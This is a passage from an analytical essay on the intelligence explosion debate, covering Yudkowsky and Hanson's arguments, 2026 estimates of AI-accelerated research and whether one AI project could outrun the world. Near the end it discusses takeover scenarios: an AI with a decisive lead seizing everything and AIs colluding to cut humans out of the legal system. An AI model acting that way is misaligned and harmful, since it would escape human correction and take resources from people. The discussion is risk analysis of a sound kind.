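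The data cannot settle the question. Whitfill and Wu had only one figure for how OpenAI divided its computing, three parts training to one part research in 2024, and they applied it to every company in every year. Their second analysis therefore assumes that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed, although that number is one of the things it is meant to study. They also had to estimate many salaries from job advertisements and websites. The first analysis is more reliable in this respect, but its elasticity fell from 2.58 to 0.89, below the threshold, when they calculated computing prices another way.

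Ho and Whitfill consider a middle case, with an elasticity of exactly 1. Extra researchers still help without extra chips, but r shrinks by computing's share of research spending. If that share is two-thirds, r falls to a third of its original value. The central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 become 0.4 to 0.63, all too low for an explosion.

Bottlenecks are a more serious problem for Yudkowsky's argument than diminishing returns. He pictured an AI rewriting itself inside the computers it already had, or quickly spreading to others. If research needs large experiments, even a million brilliant AIs would soon run short of chips, which come from an industry that no single project controls. That is closer to Hanson's picture of growth. But the evidence for this bottleneck is weak, and nobody has shown that today's large experiments are the only way to find better algorithms.

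### A rough estimate for 2026

Cunningham and colleagues avoid some of these difficulties by asking more directly how much research speeds up when a model improves. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into a single number. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7 and 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025.

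Their calculation has three steps.

1. Between 2012 and 2023, the algorithms behind language models became roughly three times as efficient each year. Cunningham and colleagues assume that research effort also tripled each year, based on more recent growth in staff and computing power. Doubling research effort then doubles efficiency, so r is about 1.
2. Making algorithms 1 per cent more efficient adds about 0.065 points to the index. Doubling their efficiency adds about 4.5 points.
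3. For the loop to speed up by itself, those 4.5 points have to at least double research effort. Each point must therefore raise it by about 15 per cent, or more exactly by 1/6.5 = 0.154 in natural logarithms.

For comparison, Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them about four times as productive, in a survey published with the Claude Mythos Preview model in April 2026. Early in 2025, studies had not clearly shown any gain, and one found that AI made experienced programmers slower. Cunningham and colleagues therefore spread a fourfold gain over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, which gives (ln 4)/16 = 0.087, or about 9 per cent per point.

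By this estimate, the feedback loop has a little over half the strength needed to reach the threshold, equivalent to a k of about 0.56 in Fermi's reactor. AI would roughly double the progress that comes from people and new hardware, but could not keep progress speeding up without them. To reach the threshold over the same 16 points, AI would have had to make research nearly twelve times as productive.

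Cunningham and colleagues call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and they have almost no direct evidence for its most important number, the effect of better models on research. The fourfold figure is also probably too high. Technical workers surveyed by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Even if engineers did become four times as fast, research would not, because it also needs computing power.

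Changing one assumption at a time shows how fragile the comparison is.

| Assumption | Gain needed per point | Gain observed per point |
|---|---|---|
| The original figures | 15% | 9% |
| AI has doubled productivity, not quadrupled it | 15% | 4% |
| The whole fourfold gain came in the last nine points | 15% | 15% |
| Algorithms improve tenfold a year, not threefold | 7% | 9% |

The third row matters because the effect has probably not been constant. Cunningham and colleagues note that the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. The loop could therefore be much stronger now than an average over 16 points suggests. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding AIs had grown 100-fold in six months, which suggests the company now finds them far more useful.

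The tenfold figure in the last row comes from a 2026 estimate by Anson Ho that covers every stage of development, not just the main training run. The row combines it with an unchanged figure for research effort, which is not quite fair because effort has probably grown faster recently too. But it shows that the loop could already be above the threshold if algorithms are improving much faster than Cunningham and colleagues assume.

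The second step may overstate the strength of the feedback loop. It uses the effect of more computing power to estimate the effect of better algorithms, which assumes that the two do the same thing. Experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest otherwise, since the best new designs brought much larger gains in large models than in small ones. If a company could not increase its computing power, better algorithms might add fewer points than before, and eventually none.

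### Narrow and broad acceleration

Even a loop above the threshold might improve only some abilities. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities needed to find better algorithms from the broad ones that make AI useful in the rest of the economy. The loop requires only the narrow ones, so progress could speed up in programming, mathematics and other work that a computer can check, while AI remains mediocre at running a company or judging which scientific questions matter.

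Improvement can also stall within AI research. Suppose half the computing power in a training run goes to a process that AI can improve, and half to one it can't. Even if AI eliminated all the computing needed for the first process, the run would still need half as much computing power as before, and AI could not reduce it further. Some parts of AI systems are already close to their limits. For example, a program that uses 50 per cent of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

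Hanson doubted that intelligence was a single thing an AI could improve in itself, and a narrow acceleration would partly support his view. A narrow acceleration could still be dangerous, because an AI that got much better at finding algorithms might discover a way to learn from very few examples and use it to acquire the broad abilities it lacked. Cunningham and colleagues think this is possible but expect a narrow acceleration to come first.

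### What the laboratories report

AI companies publish figures that sound much more dramatic than 9 per cent per point. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reports that AI wrote over 80 per cent of its approved code in May 2026, up from a few per cent in January 2025. It also reports that the share of research and development work that AI completes with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. OpenAI says it uses AI in practically every part of the company, and Google says AI helps with almost all work that involves writing code, and with technical design and research ideas.

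The companies produced these figures themselves, and outsiders have no access to the records behind them. The companies also have reasons to present their own models as useful.

The figures do not measure how much faster research has become, either. Suppose writing code takes 40 per cent of a researcher's time, and AI does four-fifths of it instantly. The researcher then works only about 1.5 times as fast. If AI instantly completed 26 per cent of all the work and the rest took as long as before, research would be 1.35 times as fast. These calculations leave out useful work that nobody would have attempted without AI, so the true effect could be larger. But they show how AI can write nearly all of a company's code without bringing the company close to an intelligence explosion.

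Another Anthropic figure shows how much the choice of measure matters. Cunningham and colleagues report that the company's engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2024. That is twice the productivity gain the engineers themselves reported, and even their estimate was probably too high. More code doesn't necessarily mean more progress, particularly when a machine can write long programs as easily as short ones.

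Yudkowsky can point to how quickly AI's contribution has grown. In little more than a year, AI went from writing a small part of Anthropic's code to writing most of it, and its share of supervised research work rose from 1 to 26 per cent in less than half a year. This also matches Christiano's prediction that AI's contribution would grow quickly but visibly, with people still doing most of the work. It fits Hanson's account of tools that help to improve other tools as well, so long as the gains remain too small to become self-sustaining.

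### How good AI is at research

Tests of AI models on research tasks help explain the companies' figures. Models do best when they can try many small changes and measure the result. Cunningham and colleagues report that, in the companies' own tests, AI generally beats people at these optimisation problems, even when the people have 8 to 40 hours. It does much worse at finding the causes of complicated faults. Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6, OpenAI's model of September 2026, fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

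AI's judgement about research is harder to test, but it seems to be improving. Anthropic compared its models' choices about what to do next with those of its researchers. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Claude models from 2025 made the better choice about half the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64 per cent of the time in April 2026. In another study, experts rated AI's research ideas highly compared with people's. A third study found that AI research agents had many weaknesses in choosing what to work on and carrying it out.

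An AI system has also carried out a whole research project by itself, coming up with ideas, running experiments and writing a paper that passed peer review for a workshop at a major machine learning conference. Chan and colleagues note that workshops can have lower standards than the main conference. They also warn that AI systems that do well on tests do not always make people more productive. They cite a study in which Whitfill, Wu and others found that many AI-written software changes passed the automatic tests but were not good enough for the project to accept.

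AI's direct improvements to its own training were modest at first. In 2025, Google DeepMind announced that AlphaEvolve, an AI agent that searches for better algorithms, had cut a language model's training time by 1 per cent, as Whitfill and Wu report. By Cunningham and colleagues' figures, a 1 per cent gain in efficiency adds less than a tenth of a point to the index, so the feedback loop was real but weak. The improvement also came from a long search, which is closer to Hanson's thousands of small insights than to Yudkowsky's AI that understands its own design well enough to make fundamental advances.

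Searching can still achieve a lot if it is quick and cheap enough. Cunningham and colleagues mention a common observation that AI agents make fast progress on an algorithm but soon run out of improvements, much as EURISKO did. Better models may get further before they stop, but nobody has yet published a good measure of how much further each new model gets.

### What more than twenty researchers concluded

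Chan and colleagues, including deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, and Jack Clark of Anthropic, reviewed much of this evidence in September 2026. They concluded that AI has not yet raised research productivity enough to trigger an intelligence explosion, but that newer systems are probably getting close. They think AI will automate most AI research within a few years, and possibly all of it.

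Their statement about the threshold relies on Cunningham and colleagues' calculation, so it is not a second measurement. It matters because people with very different positions, including staff at two of the leading companies, now take seriously an idea that Hanson gave less than a 1 per cent chance in 2008. They use "intelligence explosion" to mean years of progress in months or less, and they do not make the further claim, which Hanson also rejected, that one system would outgrow all the others.

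They are also cautious about each bottleneck. They call the evidence on computing power mixed. They have only indirect evidence that an explosion could happen despite tasks that are hard to automate, and no direct evidence that it could happen despite slow processes such as long training runs. They estimate that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the present rate of progress. This shortage may affect AI research less than fields such as biology.

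### Measurements that could settle more

Much of the missing evidence is inside AI companies. Cunningham and colleagues could find no public figures for how much computing power companies use to run AI researchers, as opposed to experiments or training. Such figures would help show how strongly better models affect research. They suggest that companies could give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and compare their progress. A much cheaper option is to ask managers how much faster their teams would work with twice as many researchers, twice as much computing power, or both.

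Ho and Whitfill also favour experiments. They propose randomly assigning researchers different computing budgets and checking whether algorithms that work in small models also work in large ones. This would directly test the disagreement between Whitfill and Wu's two analyses. But a test at the largest scale costs as much as training a leading model, so only a few companies could run it, and they would have to decide to publish the result.

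## Could one project outrun the rest of the world?

A feedback loop strong enough to set off an intelligence explosion could still speed up every AI company by about the same amount. For one project to outrun the rest, it has to extend its lead faster than its rivals can copy its advances. At the end of the Jane Street debate in 2011, Hanson agreed that growth could become very quick worldwide, and said the issue was "how local will it be?" The motion was that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their new world than the first movers in farming and industry had. Yudkowsky argued for the motion. The audience favoured him by 45 votes to 40 before the debate, and Hanson by 33 to 32 afterwards.

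In a 2008 post, Hanson called the speed of Yudkowsky's scenario the hardest part to believe. Speed mattered to him because a takeoff of a week would be much shorter than the lead one team usually has over another, or the time rivals need to react. In 2011 he added that the comparison depends on how fast everyone else is moving, since a year would be a long time in an economy that doubled every month.

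Yudkowsky also spoke of days and weeks, but the exact speed was less important to him. In December 2008 he wrote that a foom lasting two years would still "carry the weight of the argument". Hanson replied that if people noticed the AI after one year, they might have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secure for two years is difficult but not unheard of.

### What makes a lead grow

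In "Friendliness Factors", Hanson imagined several firms competing to make the next lawnmower or mobile phone, and asked what determines how much better the best product will be than the others. He listed fifteen factors, of which these six matter most to the debate about AI.

| Factor | Effect on the leader's advantage |
|---|---|
| Winning once makes it easier to win again (cumulative advantage) | Widens it |
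| Quality depends on a few crucial choices (lumpy design) | Widens it |
| A resource costs much less to seize and defend than it is worth | Widens it |
| Rivals learn what the leader is doing (information leaks) | Narrows it |
| Rivals use the same standards, so they can understand and apply what leaks | Narrows it |
| Firms need inputs from one another, so the leader's suppliers gain too | Narrows it |

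Yudkowsky agreed with the whole list and added to it. He expected competitors with very different designs to end up further apart. He also thought people racing for a single enormous prize would share less than people competing for ordinary profits. Engelbart could give away the mouse because he wasn't in that kind of race. Any number of projects can use a good idea, but an AI that took over the internet's badly defended computers could keep other AIs out of them.

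The addition he cared about most was recursivity, or how quickly a competitor's output becomes its own input. He later used a calculation to explain why most companies have so little of it. Suppose a company produces 1 per cent of the progress it relies on and gets the rest from outside. If new tools make its own researchers 50 per cent more productive, its total progress speeds up by only 0.5 per cent, far less than companies and universities routinely lose by putting obstacles in their scientists' way. If the company produced half of the progress it relied on, the same tools would speed it up by 25 per cent, and if it produced all of it, by 50 per cent.

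To outrun the rest of the world, a project therefore has to do most of the research it depends on, not just be good at research. Hanson could accept this calculation, since he thought every project gets most of its progress from other people. He and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether AI would change that.

### Trade and self-sufficiency

Hanson had written about this in a 1999 essay, "Dreams of Autarky", and posted selections from it during the debate. Autarky means economic self-sufficiency. A living cell makes most of what it needs, and small tribes once did too, but people today depend on a worldwide division of labour. Hanson thought futurists tend to forget this. For example, they imagine space colonies that supply themselves with almost everything, although self-sufficient colonies in Antarctica or under the sea would be easier to build and hardly anyone wants those.

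Hanson saw the same mistake in the idea of a local takeoff, which assumes that progress in one powerful area depends only on advances in that area, and that a small group can keep producing those advances at will. Small isolated groups become more capable over time, but small groups that trade do too, and they remain far ahead.

Yudkowsky replied that some technologies let their owner do without trade. In "Total Nano Domination", he began with computers, which helped people design better computers but never gave one country a lasting lead. A team with better software still had to buy chips from Intel and electricity from a power company, and could not use its software to improve either.

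Molecular nanotechnology, as Eric Drexler described it, would be different because a machine that builds things atom by atom could find its materials anywhere, make its own solar cells and copy itself. Yudkowsky imagined a hundred groups racing to build one, with the winner a week ahead. He cited a calculation by Robert Freitas that some kinds of self-copying machine could spread across the Earth in two days.

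Yudkowsky then argued that even this might not be enough. A country with self-copying machines would still have to design and debug weapons. Self-copying would also arrive in steps. A country might first have machines that could make 25 per cent of their own parts, then 50, then 90, while its rivals were at similar stages and still had their missiles. He was willing to believe that nanotechnology could develop gradually across many countries.

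Yudkowsky's main concern was what would happen if research became self-sufficient as well. He imagined that nanotechnology already existed and one team got brain emulations working a day before anyone else. Running on computers built with that technology, the emulations might think ten thousand times as fast as people, so an hour would give them more than a year to work on their own defects. If they used that time to become ten times faster, the next hour would give them more than eleven years. Yudkowsky did not expect this to happen, but used the example to argue that "as optimizers become more self-swallowing, races between them are more unstable".

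Hanson accepted that factories would become more automatic but did not think this would make them more self-sufficient. Different groups might each automate one stage of production and send the results to one another. Yudkowsky pointed out that an ordinary computer does its own calculations rather than sending the hard ones to distant specialised processors. That was true in 2008, but it is a poor example now, because when people use a leading language model, specialised chips in a distant data centre do nearly all the work.

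Nobody has built a factory of the kind Drexler described, and AI companies rely on other firms for chips, electricity and much of their training data. This favours Hanson, but dependence on trade limits a project only if the takeoff lasts long enough for it to need new supplies. A company that already owns a hundred thousand chips can keep using them for months without buying more. Its inability to make chips would not matter if its AIs could make large improvements with the ones it has. Whether they could depends on how much AI research needs ever larger experiments, which remains unsettled.

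### Can AIs share what they learn?

Even if AIs supplied their own ideas, they might sell or share them, though Yudkowsky expected this to be difficult. If two AIs each see an apple for the first time and form their own concept of it, they store the concept in different forms, even if they run the same code. AIs with different designs would have even more trouble sharing concepts. In 2008, programmers starting a new AI system could sometimes obtain raw data, but they almost never bought knowledge that another AI had learned. Yudkowsky expected improvements to source code to be just as hard to pass on. An AI could change its own code much more easily than it could adapt the change for a rival with a different design, so it would keep most of the benefit.

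Hanson replied in "Shared AI Wins" that new technologies usually begin in many forms and then settle on a few. Steam-powered cars and pneumatic mail once looked like serious possibilities. He argued that AI researchers in 2008 had incompatible designs partly because they were interested in writing papers, and that companies selling real products would try much harder to share standards. He also argued that people who start from scratch rarely beat established groups that accumulate improvements together.

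Hanson was right about standards, because the leading language models share the Transformer design and an improvement to one company's training method will often help another company too. Yudkowsky was right that learned knowledge is hard to move directly, because engineers generally cannot take a skill out of one network and install it in another. But they can train one model on another's answers, a method called distillation, so a company that sells access to its model also gives its rivals material to learn from. In the same post, Hanson dismissed as "pure fantasy" the idea of creating human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture, but language models have come much closer to that than he thought possible.

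Secrecy could still protect a lead. In 2011 Hanson said that firms try to keep secrets and mostly fail. He added that a team may have thirty insights its rivals lack, but they may have thirty that it lacks, so its overall advantage is small. Yudkowsky answered that the National Security Agency, the US agency that intercepts communications, keeps its secrets and that companies could too if they were willing to pay for it.

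Yudkowsky and Hanson also discussed a suggestion, which Yudkowsky attributed to Shulman, that a company whose emulations ran 10 per cent faster would soon take the whole market. Yudkowsky himself mentioned a study, which he remembered as McKinsey's, in which some factories were five times as productive as others, yet the worst took ten years to go out of business. He conceded that the faster company would not soon take the whole market in practice, but only because real markets are inefficient.

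### Who gets left behind

Yudkowsky thought the better guide to AI was the rise of humans, from which chimpanzees gained nothing. Hanson preferred the examples of farming and industry, which spread well beyond the people who began them.

In 2011, Hanson argued that the main human advantage over chimpanzees was culture, which lets each generation build on what earlier ones learned, rather than a better brain design. Culture brings only minor benefits until a species has enough traits to support it, such as language and free hands, and then the benefits become very large. Chimpanzees could not copy enough of human culture to share those benefits. By contrast, later farmers and manufacturers could learn from earlier ones, so they also made big gains.

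If that is correct, a lead lasts when others cannot copy it. Rival AI companies resemble the second farmers much more than they resemble chimpanzees. They use similar designs, buy similar chips and hire one another's staff, so the first farmers may be a good precedent for competition between them. Chimpanzees may be a better precedent for what happens to people without AI. Yudkowsky wrote that even if AIs traded all their improvements among themselves, nobody could install those improvements in a human brain. Humanity would be like a country that no one can invest in and that cannot adopt any new technology.

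### How a small lead could become a large one

Competition between AI companies has been close in recent years. In September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, but did not publish its training method. A little over four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which did about as well as the full version of o1 in mathematics and programming, according to DeepSeek's own tests. DeepSeek described how it had trained R1 and published the weights, the numbers that store what a network has learned, so anyone with enough hardware could run it. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad within days of each other.

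These cases fit Hanson's expectation that good ideas leak or that several teams find them at about the same time. But there are only two, and both come from a period when people still did most AI research. Yudkowsky expected leads to grow once AI did the research itself.

A lead can become more important without getting longer. Suppose one company's closest rival is always four months behind. At the ordinary pace, the rival is missing four months of progress. If progress becomes ten times as fast, the rival is missing 40 months of ordinary progress, as long as the time from the release of GPT-4 in March 2023 to July 2026.

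The effect on the amount of work AIs can do is even larger, because improvements multiply. If software efficiency doubles every four and a half months, a four-month lead makes the leader's software about 1.9 times as efficient as its rival's. If efficiency doubles ten times as often, the same lead makes it about 470 times as efficient. If the leader has a tenth of the world's AI chips and everyone else is four months behind, its AIs do about a fifth as much work as all the others together at the ordinary pace, and more than fifty times as much at the faster pace.

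This calculation assumes that for those four months the rivals learn nothing from the leader and the faster pace continues. If the rivals copy its methods after two weeks, the advantage falls below a factor of 2.2. The leader might respond by publishing less and keeping its best model for its own use, which would lengthen the lag when a long lag was most valuable. If progress then slowed for everyone, the rivals would catch up within four months, unless the leader had used the time to stop them.

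Outsiders may not be able to see how large the lead is. Rankings compare released models, but a company can use a better one internally for months. The public knew about OpenAI's experimental Olympiad model because the company chose to announce the result. The lead could be larger than it appears if the leader is holding back its best work, or smaller if its rivals are.

### What depends on the answer

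Yudkowsky distinguished three possibilities. If progress is smooth enough, no project pulls far ahead, even when projects share nothing. If progress is steeper, one project can dominate the others, but only if projects stop sharing. If progress comes in sudden jumps, a single discovery might make one project able to take over the world, even if everyone had shared everything until then. He thought nanotechnology probably belonged in the second case and AI in the third.

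In "Total Tech Wars", Hanson warned that talk of cliffs could itself be dangerous. People can see any large technology as a winner-take-all war, and if enough of them do, they will stop cooperating and start the war they feared. He wanted a specific reason to think that AI differed from every earlier technology. He also suggested that rival projects buy shares in one another, so that each would profit if another won. He modeled this on the board game Imperial, in which the players are bankers who lend money to warring countries. A player whose country is threatened can sometimes buy control of the attacker instead of fighting it.

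Yudkowsky accepted the danger of self-fulfilling fears in the middle case, but not in the last one. In his made-up example, an AI that had a decisive lead and did not care about people would gain 10 units of whatever it wanted by trading with us and 1,000 by taking everything. If it could take everything at little risk, trade would not protect anyone. The example assumes the lead that Hanson doubted, so it shows why locality matters but is not evidence that locality is likely.

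Yudkowsky and Hanson also disagreed about whether it would be bad for one power to be in charge. Bostrom calls a world with a single decision-maker at the highest level a singleton. That decision-maker could be an AI or a democratic world government. In "Singletons Rule OK", Yudkowsky argued that without a singleton, powerful minds would waste vast resources defending themselves from one another, and nobody could stop the cruellest of them from torturing others in private. Hanson was open to a good singleton but feared that people might fight a war to create one. He said that announcing a plan to build an AI that would take over the world would seem like a declaration of war on it, however kind the AI's goals. Yudkowsky thought this unfair, because he wanted the AI to work out what humanity as a whole would want on reflection rather than impose its programmers' opinions.

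If one system does outrun the world, its goals will determine what happens next, and people will not be able to correct them. Yudkowsky therefore wanted researchers to work out how to give an AI the right goals before anyone built one. He did not think tests on a weak AI would show how it would behave once it was strong, and he wrote that "the price of one mistake can be instant death". Hanson instead proposed treating AI developers somewhat like the owners of pit bulls, who should be able to pay for any harm their animals do. Developers would have to show, perhaps by buying insurance, that they could cover plausible damage, and their insurers would make them test their systems and slow down where necessary. This could work well for ordinary accidents, but not for the loss of the world, which no insurer could cover or survive.

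Hanson argued in *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now* (2017) that the chance of foom should decide how much society spends on AI risk now. In the same piece he compared AIs with organisations. Firms, cities and nations are more powerful than most individuals, and in his view smarter too, yet people have mostly kept them under control without understanding how they work inside. The comparison is helpful but incomplete, because organisations consist of people, who can refuse orders or resign. In 2019 Hanson told AI Impacts that money spent early on AI risk cannot be spent later, when people will know more about the risk.

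A reply on LessWrong, *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk*, objects that Christiano doubts foom and still considers the work urgent. Yudkowsky also saw a danger even if no single project pulled ahead. He feared that many AIs improving together would agree to cut humans out of the legal system, since they could coordinate with one another far better than with humans. Hanson replied that AIs would need property rights to keep the peace among themselves, and that robbing humans would put those rights at risk. Even a tiny share of such a rich economy would be enough for people to live on. But the AIs' need for property rights protects people only if the AIs cannot write a rule that takes property from humans and leaves their own secure, as human societies have often done to groups too weak to object.
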